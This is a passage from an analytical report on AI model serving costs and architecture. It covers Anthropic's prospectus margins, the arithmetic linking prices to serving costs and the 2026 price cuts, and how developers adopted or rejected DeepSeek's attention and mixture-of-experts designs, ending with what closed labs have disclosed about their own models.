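| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 | −$1.67 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | +$0.97 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's S-1 filing (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports the inverse, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, as $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter.

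Anthropic's third quarter was worse (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the swing from profit to loss to the short-term compute, which cost more than Anthropic's long-term contracts. A company's cost per token can therefore rise because it had to rent chips in a hurry, even if its models don't change.

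Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute expense does not establish a gross margin, because compute expense includes more than serving customers. Training new models is one example. After all compute expense, 52% of revenue was left in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The margin on serving alone must be higher, since serving accounts for only part of the compute expense, unless other direct costs such as payments to resellers are large.

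### The 85% figure

The figure most often quoted for Anthropic's profitability is the one in the title of Palazzolo's column *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published after the prospectus came out. Even in its best quarter, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after all computing costs, so the 85% figure must leave out a large part of those costs.

The accounts are consistent with the 85% figure being a gross margin on serving customers. If so, serving would have cost 15% of second-quarter revenue, or $1.7 billion. That is 31% of the quarter's compute expense, and the other $3.8 billion would have gone to training, research and other uses.

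An older margin figure also implies that serving took a little over a third of Anthropic's compute spending. Sri Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% for 2025, up from −94% in 2024. At that margin, serving would have cost 60% of 2025 revenue, or about $2.75 billion, out of roughly $7.4 billion spent on compute that year.

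These calculations make the interpretation plausible but don't confirm it. The 85% could equally describe API sales alone, or leave out free users, and either would make it a poor basis for estimating the company's average cost per token. The calculation below uses it only as an assumption.

Muppidi puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33% in 2025, down from 40% in 2024 and below the company's forecast of 46%. The main cause was a jump in what OpenAI paid cloud providers to run its models for users. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot check this figure against its accounts. The figure also predates the efficiency gains and price cuts of 2026.

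### From a price ratio to a cost ratio

Rearranging the formula from the first section gives cost = price × (1 − gross margin). Dividing one seller's cost by the other's gives:

Cost ratio = price ratio × (1 − closed lab's margin) / (1 − DeepSeek's margin)

Suppose a closed model's price is 30 times that of a DeepSeek model, and gross margins are 85% for the closed lab and 50% for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek charges $1, its cost is $0.50, while the closed lab charges $30 and its cost is $4.50. The closed lab's cost is therefore 9 times DeepSeek's, and the difference in margins accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3 in price.

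All three inputs are invented, although 30 is close to the ratio between Opus 5.5 and V4.1-Flash off-peak, which is 27 for input and 33 for output. The result depends on the margins as much as on the prices:

| Closed laboratory's margin | DeepSeek's margin | Cost ratio when the price ratio is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 4.5 |
| 85% | 50% | 9 |
| 85% | 83% | 26 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 33% | 50% | 40 |

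The 83% in the third row is DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales in the first seven months of 2026, according to press reports. If that figure and the 85% are both right and measure the same thing, the two companies' margins are nearly equal, so the cost ratio is close to the price ratio. If DeepSeek only breaks even, the same prices imply a cost ratio of 4.5.

A cost ratio of 9 would still not be a ratio of engineering skill. Several other differences could produce it:

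- **Model size.** A closed model of the size and design of Kimi K3, which costs 3.5 times as much to serve as V4-Pro, could account for a factor of 3.5 with no difference in engineering.
- **Speed.** Raising R1's output from 25 to 125 tokens a second per user multiplied the cost on a GB200 rack by 3.4. A laboratory that promises faster answers has to pay for smaller batches.
- **Chips.** A laboratory that rents its chips pays the mark-up of 1.5 to 2.1 times used above, and more for short-term capacity.
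- **Utilisation.** A service that has to keep spare capacity for sudden demand pays for idle hours.

The first two factors multiply to about 12, which is more than the full ratio of 9, so architecture could contribute nothing to it in this example. Architecture could also contribute nearly all of it if the closed model were about as large as DeepSeek's and ran at the same speed on similar chips. Prices and margins alone aren't enough to tell which case is true, so the design analysis and the benchmarks are stronger evidence on this question.

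### Competition or lower costs

The companies attribute their 2026 price cuts to efficiency, though that is not the only possible explanation. OpenAI said it had made the systems that serve GPT-5.6 more efficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 5. Woolf sees no sign that the cheaper models give worse answers.

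Competition better explains the timing of the price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on 30 July, the day before DeepSeek officially released V4-Flash, which had been available as a preview since April. OpenAI's announcement included a chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cheaper models. Woolf argues that developers can now swap one model for another by changing a setting, so no company can charge much more than a rival for similar work. Axios also cites pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

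Some of the discounts were also temporary. The August cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's price was for three months, and Google's low price for Gemini 3.8 Flash ends on a fixed date. These offers look more like attempts to win customers than the result of lower serving costs, because a fall in serving costs doesn't end on a set date. But Anthropic also introduced Sonnet 5 at a temporary price and made that price permanent in August.

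The size of the July cut helps to separate the explanations. If its costs had stayed the same, OpenAI could have cut Luna's price by 80% without a loss only if its gross margin on the model had been at least 80%. At an 85% margin, serving Luna would have cost $0.15 per dollar of the old price, and the cut to $0.20 would have reduced the margin to 25%. At 33%, OpenAI's average margin for 2025, serving Luna would have cost $0.67, and that cost would have had to fall by 70% for OpenAI to avoid a loss. Luna's own margin could have been inside or outside this range.

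The September price is harder to explain by a lower margin alone. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 for input, a tenth of what GPT-5.6 Luna cost in June. Even a seller that had started with an 85% margin would lose money at that price unless its costs fell by a third. So either the cost of serving OpenAI's smallest model fell considerably over the summer, or OpenAI sells it at a loss. GPT-6 Luna is a new model, so it could be cheaper to run because it is smaller or has a better architecture.

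OpenAI's July price cut can't have come from a new architecture, because it applied to a model only weeks old. OpenAI must have saved money through software, number formats or chips, or accepted a thinner margin. The September and October cuts could partly reflect design changes, since they came with new models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* lists that model's price as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5 is 90% cheaper for short prompts and 50% cheaper for long ones. Serving costs could explain the difference, because long prompts need more attention work and a larger KV cache. But Anthropic may also charge more for long prompts because agents send them and agent developers will pay more, while competition is fiercest for short, simple jobs.

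Anthropic's accounts are some evidence of real efficiency gains. If the 40% margin for 2025 and the 85% figure measure the same thing, the cost of serving a dollar's worth of tokens fell from 60 cents to 15 within about a year, mostly before the big price cuts of September. The main Claude models did not get more expensive, so higher prices can't explain the drop, although customers may have moved to models with wider margins. Better software, newer chips, new designs and fuller use of each chip could all have contributed.

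The accounts also suggest that most of the effect of Anthropic's own price cuts is still to come. According to Sacra, the company estimates that lower prices reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. When the quarter ended, Fable 5.1 had been on sale for only a month and Opus 5.5 for nine days. In data from Vercel, a software company that routes requests to many providers, the average price per token in October was 43% of its April level, while customers' total spending rose.

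## Use of the same designs by other open-weight developers

DeepSeek publishes its designs, so other developers can test whether they work with different data, chips and customers. Developers also copy designs to save time. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519B-parameter model that the Korean company SK Telecom built with MLA in about four months, using a fixed amount of computing power. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version, for which the team kept MLA and relied on another laboratory's findings to choose the number of attention heads. Adoption of this kind shows that a design is safe to copy, but it adds no new comparison with the alternatives, so developers that ran their own comparisons provide better evidence.

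| Model | Developer | Released | Total / active parameters | Attention | Origin of the attention design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400B / 17B | GQA | Google |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1.04T / 33B | MLA | DeepSeek |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | October 2025 | 230B / 10B | GQA | Google |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 744B / 40B | MLA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek |
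| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 428B / 23B | Sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers | MiniMax, based on GQA |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Linear attention in 69 layers, MLA in 24 | Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688B / 33B | MLA | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | Linear attention in three quarters of layers, GQA in the rest | Academic work on linear attention, and GQA |
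| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | August 2026 | 320B / 18B | Linear attention in 34 layers, DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 11 | Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September 2026 | 1.02T / 42B | GQA, limited to a sliding window in 60 of 70 layers | Google |

Linear attention compresses all the earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of storing an entry for every token. Its cache therefore doesn't grow with the text, but the model can't look up individual earlier tokens.

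All ten models use mixture-of-experts, but their attention designs differ widely. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among eleven high-performing open-weight models they compared in September 2026. Of the nine from developers other than DeepSeek, eight were MoE models, but only three used MLA or DeepSeek's sparse attention.

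Other developers have also adopted much of DeepSeek's approach to MoE. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 all use many small experts and activate a few per token, but differ in details such as the shared expert and the balancing method. Raschka notes that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick instead activates two experts per token, each four times as wide as V3's, and uses MoE in only every other layer.

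### Kimi K2: V3's layout at a trillion parameters

Moonshot based Kimi K2 on V3's architecture, and the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), explains what it changed and why. Both models have 61 layers and use eight experts per token. Moonshot raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads from 128 to 64 and made only the first layer dense. K2 has 54% more total parameters than V3 but 13% fewer active parameters.

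Moonshot added experts because, in its scaling experiments, models with more experts reached a lower loss. Moonshot varied the total number of experts but kept the number of active experts fixed, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with V3's ratio of 32 total experts per active expert needed 1.15 times as much training arithmetic as a model with K2's ratio of 48. Moonshot stopped at 48 because larger ratios make the infrastructure more complex.

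Moonshot calculated that K2 would need 83% more arithmetic with 128 attention heads than with 64 to process a text of 128,000 tokens, so halving the heads saved about 45%. Doubling the heads increases little besides the attention work, so attention must account for roughly 83% of K2's arithmetic at that length. In exchange for the saving, Moonshot accepted a loss 0.5% to 1.2% higher in its test models.

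MLA also complicated training. Moonshot used the Muon optimiser, and in its tests models learned more from the same data with Muon than with the usual AdamW. But with Muon, the attention scores of a 53B-parameter test model grew past 1,000, a level that can make training unstable. Qwen3's remedy is to divide each key by its own size, which is hard to combine with MLA. Moonshot instead shrank an attention head's query and key weights whenever its scores passed 100. It then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in loss.

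Z.ai had trouble with the same combination of Muon and MLA, and fixed it by adjusting each head's weights separately. Moonshot later used a similar method for K3. Both companies also decided that V3 had too many heads for their purposes. MLA therefore worked for other laboratories, but they changed DeepSeek's training recipe and settings. A laboratory that trained one model with plain MLA and V3's settings could easily underestimate the design.

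### GLM-5: converting a finished model to sparse attention

GLM-5 combines MoE, MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Z.ai first trained the model with ordinary MLA, then trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, and finally trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 20 billion tokens. *GLM-5* lists DeepSeek's budget for the same step in V3.2 as 943.7 billion tokens. GLM-5's full training run covered 28.5 trillion tokens, so the switch took less than 0.1% of the total.

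Z.ai estimates that sparse attention cuts the attention arithmetic on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It compared the versions before and after the conversion on four tests with 128,000 tokens of context. Scores with sparse attention were equal or slightly better on two tests of finding planted facts. The score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 79.7 to 86.0, and the score on HotpotQA fell from 66.3 to 63.0. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, so a model that attends to only part of the text could plausibly do worse on them, but one drop of three points is too little to establish this.

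Z.ai also tested more efficient kinds of attention by converting a finished 9B model and continuing its training. The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens on RULER, which tests how well models find and combine information in long texts.

| Change to the model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window in every other layer | 75.3 | 44.9 |
| Sliding window in half the layers, chosen by a search | 75.3 | 69.6 |
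| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) in half the layers | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| Simplified linear attention in half the layers | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention in every layer, on a different model | 79.2 | 78.9 |

DeepSeek's method lost almost nothing even though Z.ai applied it to every layer. The comparison isn't exact, because Z.ai ran the last test on GLM-4.7-Flash, an MoE model that already used MLA. Z.ai calls the method "lossless by construction", but its own results contradict this. When it trained only the indexer, the score fell from 79.2 to 71.4, and the model recovered only after joint training on 150 billion tokens.

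Later results show that a model with this design can compete with closed ones. GLM-5.2 keeps MLA and sparse attention and lets several layers share one selection of tokens. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four benchmarks of coding, research and office work into one score. GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on that score six months after GPT-5.2 came out. They acknowledge that public benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to daily use.

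For GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai combined DeepSeek's sparse attention with Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's form of linear attention. Linear attention had done badly in Z.ai's February tests, but there Z.ai had converted a finished model, so the results are weak evidence about a model that uses linear attention from the start of training.

### Developers that kept grouped-query attention

According to Tan and colleagues, Mistral's Medium 3.5 uses GQA in every layer, and so does K2-Horizon, a 375B model unrelated to Kimi K2. Alibaba pairs GQA with linear attention in its largest Qwen model, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 mixes ordinary attention with Mamba, another design that keeps a fixed-size state. The developer of the small MiniCPM models used MLA in 2024 but has used GQA-based designs since 2025.

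The drawbacks of MLA described earlier, in software, on chips with little arithmetic power and in normalising keys, could explain these choices. GQA's disadvantage in memory also depends on the number of groups. With eight groups, it stores 3.6 times as many numbers per layer as MLA. A test model in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has four groups of 128 numbers and stores 1,024 numbers per layer, 1.8 times as many as V3's 576.

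Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all sell models for long coding sessions, where a small cache and cheap processing of long inputs save the most. Their design choices are therefore a weaker guide for a lab whose users mostly send short questions, or one that will pay more for a small gain in quality.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention and then left it again

The Chinese company MiniMax had more experience with efficient attention than most developers. In 2025 its Text-01 and M1 models used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Later that year it released M2, which uses full attention in every layer. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the company's head of pre-training, explains the change.

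The main reason was quality, which MiniMax found hard to measure. On the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU and MATH, the mixed design had looked as good as full attention. At larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. The team made a test for this weakness and improved the design until it passed, but didn't know whether the test would still predict performance in a larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses they hadn't looked for. Harder tasks also need far more experiments to distinguish a small difference from noise.

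Software was another obstacle. Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision storage, and at the time MiniMax still had to work out how to combine it with prompt caching and speculative decoding. Without those, a design that needs less arithmetic may not be cheaper to serve.

MiniMax had also tried converting a model to sliding-window attention by continuing its training, but the model's performance fell as texts grew longer. According to Sun, a model develops the attention heads that search distant text early in training, and later training can hardly change them. Z.ai's experiments support this, since its simplest sliding-window conversion did worst.

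Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention. The evidence in the post came from linear attention and sliding windows, and the post reported no test of MLA or of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Many readers took the post as a rejection of efficient attention in general, but tscholak (2025) disputed that interpretation within days in *Trouble in LA LA Land*.

MiniMax changed course eight months later. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and Sun co-wrote the paper that describes it. The method, MiniMax Sparse Attention, works on the same principle as DeepSeek's, but it is built on GQA and selects 16 blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. Each GQA group chooses its own blocks, whereas all heads in DeepSeek's version share one selection. Lai and colleagues say that reading whole blocks is efficient on a wider range of GPUs.

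To test the method, they trained three 109B-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each. One used GQA with full attention throughout. Another used sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third began with full attention and switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
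| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that used sparse attention from the start matched or beat full attention on most tests, while the model converted to it late scored a few points lower in mathematics and programming. After more training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It scored 2.1 points lower than full attention on a group of tests that involve finding and ranking documents, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as future work. Sun's worry about hidden weaknesses therefore still applies, though these results cover far more tests than the early ones that misled MiniMax.

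The paper also compares the saving in arithmetic with the resulting speedup. At a million tokens, GQA needs 28.4 times as much attention arithmetic per token as sparse attention. On H800 GPUs with custom software, sparse attention ran 14.2 times as fast as GQA in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decode. The speedup is smaller than the saving in arithmetic because choosing the blocks, gathering the data and balancing the work also take time.

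### What Kimi K3's price says about architecture

Kimi K3 has many of the features that DeepSeek credits for its low prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model activates 16 of 896 experts per layer, stores most of its weights in 4 bits and uses MLA in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) adds that the company runs prefill and decode separately, serves more than 90% of coding input from the cache and recommends groups of at least 64 chips.

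Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which are 20 and 25 times V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices respectively. The cache sizes in the table assume that K3's MLA layers store as much per token as V3's, and leave out the fixed-size states. The hardware costs are SemiAnalysis's figures for agent sessions on GB300 racks at 50 tokens a second per user.

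| | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters for output | 16B | 104B | 6.5 |
| Cache per token | 0.9 KB | 28 KB | 31 |
| Hardware cost per million tokens | $0.006 | $0.038 | 6.3 |
| Price of cached input per million tokens | $0.003 | $0.30 | 100 |
| Price of the median coding request | 0.15 cents | 6.5 cents | 42 |

K3 costs about six times as much to run as V4.1-Flash, but a typical coding request costs the customer 42 times as much. Size and design can explain the sixfold difference in running cost, leaving a factor of almost seven due to other causes. At SemiAnalysis's hardware cost, serving the median request would take about 0.54 cents, a twelfth of what Moonshot charges. If Moonshot rented its chips at 2.1 times the owner's cost and kept them busy half the time, the request would cost 2.3 cents, and it would still keep about 65% of the price. Moonshot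 hasn't disclosed which chips serve K3, so its costs may be higher.

Moonshot had little reason to charge less. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, demand was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for lack of computing power. K3 also competed with much more expensive models. Cloutier and colleagues found that it scored above Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, though they still preferred Fable for their own work. At launch, K3 cost 40% less per token than Claude Opus 5 for input, output and cached input. After Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in September, the median coding request cost 5.9 cents on Opus 5.5, less than on K3 at its launch price.

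Moonshot credits its attention design and caching with allowing a "highly competitive" price for a model of K3's size. These may well lower its costs, since a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with full attention in every layer would be more expensive to run on long texts. But a seller can keep such savings instead of lowering its price.

A low price doesn't require DeepSeek's attention designs either. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash was already cheaper than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash when the latter launched. Tan and colleagues list the MiMo models that came before and after Xiaomi's model, V2-Flash and V2.6-Pro, both of which combine sliding-window layers with ordinary attention to the whole text. Xiaomi may be accepting a thin margin, so its price, like Moonshot's, is weak evidence of its serving costs.

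## What closed laboratories have disclosed about their own models

Anyone can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5 and count the experts. Outsiders can't do this with the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep closed, so they depend on evidence of uneven quality. Published artefacts, such as weights, are the most reliable because anyone can check them, but they describe only the models that a company chose to publish. Official statements come from people who know the facts and decide which ones to leave out. Press reports repeat what a company or an unnamed source told a journalist. Outsiders can also use something visible, such as a model's speed or price, to infer a design that might have produced it.

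### Google's mixture-of-experts models

Google has said more than once that its Gemini models use mixture-of-experts (MoE). When it announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, it told developers that a new MoE approach made the model more efficient (Google, 2024). DeepSeek published its first MoE paper only a month before that announcement and released V2 three months after it. A model of Gemini's size takes many months to design and train, so Google must have chosen MoE before it could have read DeepSeek's work.

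*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini team, describes the 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers and explains that this design lets a model's total capacity grow without a matching rise in the cost of serving each token. DeepSeek claims the same advantage for its own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same description of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google did not adapt from an earlier model.

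Both documents cite the same eight works on MoE, published between 2017 and 2024, and none of them is by DeepSeek. A company can use an idea without citing it, so the list doesn't prove that Google took nothing from DeepSeek. Neither document gives the details that might show an influence, such as the number of experts, the share that is active, the balancing method or the type of attention. The Gemini 2.5 report credits "new modeling advances" for the model's handling of inputs of up to a million tokens, but doesn't describe them. The Gemini 4 models came out later, so documents from 2025 can't establish how Google built them.

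The same report gives another reason a model can be both cheap and capable. Google trains its Flash models and smaller ones by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a large one, and the report describes a significant gain in quality. A laboratory with a strong large model can therefore lower the cost of serving a given level of ability without changing its attention mechanism or mixture-of-experts design.

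Google also publishes weights for its smaller Gemma models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dense and MoE models with 2.3B to 31B parameters. According to NVIDIA, the 31B model alternates between sliding-window layers and layers that attend to the whole text, and the latter use "unified Keys and Values". If this means that one vector serves as both key and value, those layers need only half the usual cache. V3's latent vector also stands in for both, but NVIDIA's description doesn't mention compression like MLA's. Google designed Gemma 4 31B to run on consumer GPUs, so it is weak evidence about the design of a Gemini model that serves thousands of users at once.

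### OpenAI's published weights

OpenAI has not disclosed the size or design of GPT-4 or of the closed models that followed it. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 was an MoE model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI did not confirm.

The firmest evidence about OpenAI's engineering comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. The table compares the larger model, as described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), with two DeepSeek models. The expert and cache sizes are calculated from the published dimensions, assuming two bytes per cached number for gpt-oss.

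| | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Total / active parameters | 671B / 37B | 117B / 5.1B | 284B / 13B |
| Active share | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Experts per layer, chosen per token | 256, 8 | 128, 4 | 256, 6 |
| Parameters per expert | 44M | 25M | 25M |
| Format of the expert weights | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
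| Attention | MLA | GQA, with a 128-token window in half the layers | Merged entries, sparse selection |
| Long-range cache per token | 70 KB | 37 KB | 3.5 KB |

The experts in gpt-oss closely resemble those in DeepSeek's models. The model has many small experts and activates a small share of them, and each is the same size as the experts DeepSeek used in V4-Flash eight months later. OpenAI also published a model with 4-bit experts before DeepSeek did. It ran the later stages of training with the expert weights already in the 4-bit format, which takes 4.25 bits per weight including the scales, the same as in V4. The format let the 117B model fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

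For attention, OpenAI used GQA with eight groups in gpt-oss rather than MLA, which DeepSeek had published 15 months earlier. A layer that attends to the whole text stores 8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers per token, compared with 576 in V3, which uses MLA. But just 18 of the 36 layers do this. The others attend only to the last 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing. For tokens further back than that, gpt-oss stores an average of 512 numbers per token in each layer, slightly fewer than V3. OpenAI traces the alternating pattern to its 2020 model GPT-3.

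gpt-oss shows that by August 2025 OpenAI could build and serve a sparse MoE model with 4-bit weights and a fairly small cache, without any of DeepSeek's attention designs. It doesn't show that OpenAI's closed models work the same way. The model card mentions no architecture shared with them, only a tokenizer that extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and reasoning training with techniques similar to those used for o3. A company that gives a model away also has a reason to hold back its best ideas, so the absence of MLA from gpt-oss is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 uses it or something better.

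### Two percentages and an 80% price cut

On 29 July 2026, the day before it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, OpenAI published *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an account of how it made the GPT-5.6 family cheaper to run. OpenAI reports that rewriting the GPU kernels lowered the total cost of serving by 20%, and that a better draft model for speculative decoding raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this work, rewriting the kernels and running hundreds of experiments on its own draft model.

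If the two gains are independent and the second applies to the whole cost, serving costs fall to

0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70

of what they were, a 1.4-fold improvement. This is generous, because speculative decoding speeds up only the writing of the answer and does nothing for the prompt. The price fell five-fold. A factor of about 3.5 must have come from other savings or from a thinner margin.

OpenAI says that load balancing "dramatically reduced" its costs but doesn't give a number. To close the gap on its own, load balancing would have had to cut the remaining cost by 71%. Better balancing can have an effect that large when the starting point is poor. In the SGLang team's test, spreading the experts evenly made decode 2.5 times as fast as it was with no expert balancing. OpenAI was already serving a billion users, so it is unlikely to have started with no balancing.

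The pattern of the price cuts also fits the two figures poorly. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the lower prices as passing efficiency gains on to customers. But on that day Luna became 80% cheaper, Terra 20% cheaper and Sol no cheaper, even though Sol is the model whose draft model OpenAI says it improved. A 30% fall in costs would more than cover Terra's cut.

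The cuts were also uniform across token types. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that Luna's input, cached input and output prices all fell by exactly 80%. Speculative decoding makes output cheaper but not cached input, so prices that followed costs would have fallen by different amounts. The new price looks chosen to beat competitors. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, notes that Luna's new price of $1.20 per million output tokens was below the $1.50 Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

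The engineering gains do make the price cut easier to afford. With costs 30% lower, the gross margin OpenAI needed on Luna before the cut to avoid a loss after it drops from 80% to 71%. A margin of 85% before the cut would have fallen to 48%, compared with 25% without the savings. OpenAI could therefore have made most of the price reduction by giving up profit and still have sold Luna well above cost.

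Some of the savings in the July account come from reducing the number of tokens a task takes, or the share billed at the full rate, without changing the price of a token. OpenAI's agent software limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default and loads descriptions of extra tools only when the model needs them. It also adds new messages only at the end of the conversation, so the earlier text still matches the stored cache. Customers who build their own agents have to arrange these measures themselves.

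OpenAI's account contains almost nothing about GPT-5.6's architecture. It does mention that work has to be divided among "accelerators, the model's sub-networks, and computing cores". Experts are sub-networks, and only MoE models have to divide work evenly among them, so GPT-5.6 is probably an MoE model, though OpenAI doesn't use the term. OpenAI also doesn't describe the attention or the number format. The account gives more detail about software, including routing requests by cache availability, tuning kernels, drafting tokens and reusing stored prompts. DeepSeek does all of these too, and none of them depends on the model's design.

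### Anthropic's statement about Opus 5.5

Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters any current Claude model has, whether the models use MoE, what kind of attention they use, how large their KV caches are, or what number format their weights are stored in. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article about Claude Opus 5, says Anthropic revealed little about how it built the model beyond some aspects of its training and controls.

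The most relevant official statement came with Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. As Woolf quotes it, Anthropic wrote that the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that the price reflects this. The statement doesn't include how much less or why. The reason could be fewer active parameters, a smaller cache, lower precision or better drafting. It might also be shorter answers, if Anthropic meant compute per task rather than per token.

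A second figure from the same day measures the customer's bill rather than that saving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the cost of running the model on typical workloads at 40% below that of Opus 5. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, the company attributes part of the reduction to the model's using fewer tokens. The rest comes from lower prices, whose effect depends on the workload. For the median coding request, where 96% of the input is cached, the new prices alone lower the bill by 45%. For a request with nothing in the cache, they lower it by 20%, and the model would have to use a quarter fewer tokens to reach 40%.

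If the new prices track compute and the profit margin is unchanged, Opus 5.5 would take 20% less compute to serve a fresh token and 60% less to serve a cached one. A smaller KV cache could explain the new prices, but so could a new storage system or a decision to compete harder for agent customers, who read far more cached text than other customers.

Some secondary websites describe Claude as a dense model, but they cite no evidence. Other developers' choices are indirect evidence that Claude uses MoE. Google states that Gemini uses it, and OpenAI's published models and all ten open-weight models compared in the previous section use it too.

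Anthropic has been slightly more open about training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The essay counts as an official statement because of his position, but the model is now more than two years old, and the figure doesn't include the cost of serving it.

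### What the laboratories' leaders said in early 2025

Amodei wrote the essay as part of a wider reaction to R1, which had just cut Nvidia's share price by about 17%. Leaders at all three laboratories played down DeepSeek's achievement. Their remarks were narrower than the claim they are often quoted to support, which is that closed models already contained the same designs.

Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was referring to R1's reasoning, which comes from training the model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and not to MLA, mixture of experts or serving software. Chen also argued that being able to serve a model cheaply, especially with slower responses, doesn't imply being able to build a better one. His point about slower responses was fair, because DeepSeek's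 low costs in February 2025 depended on giving each user only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

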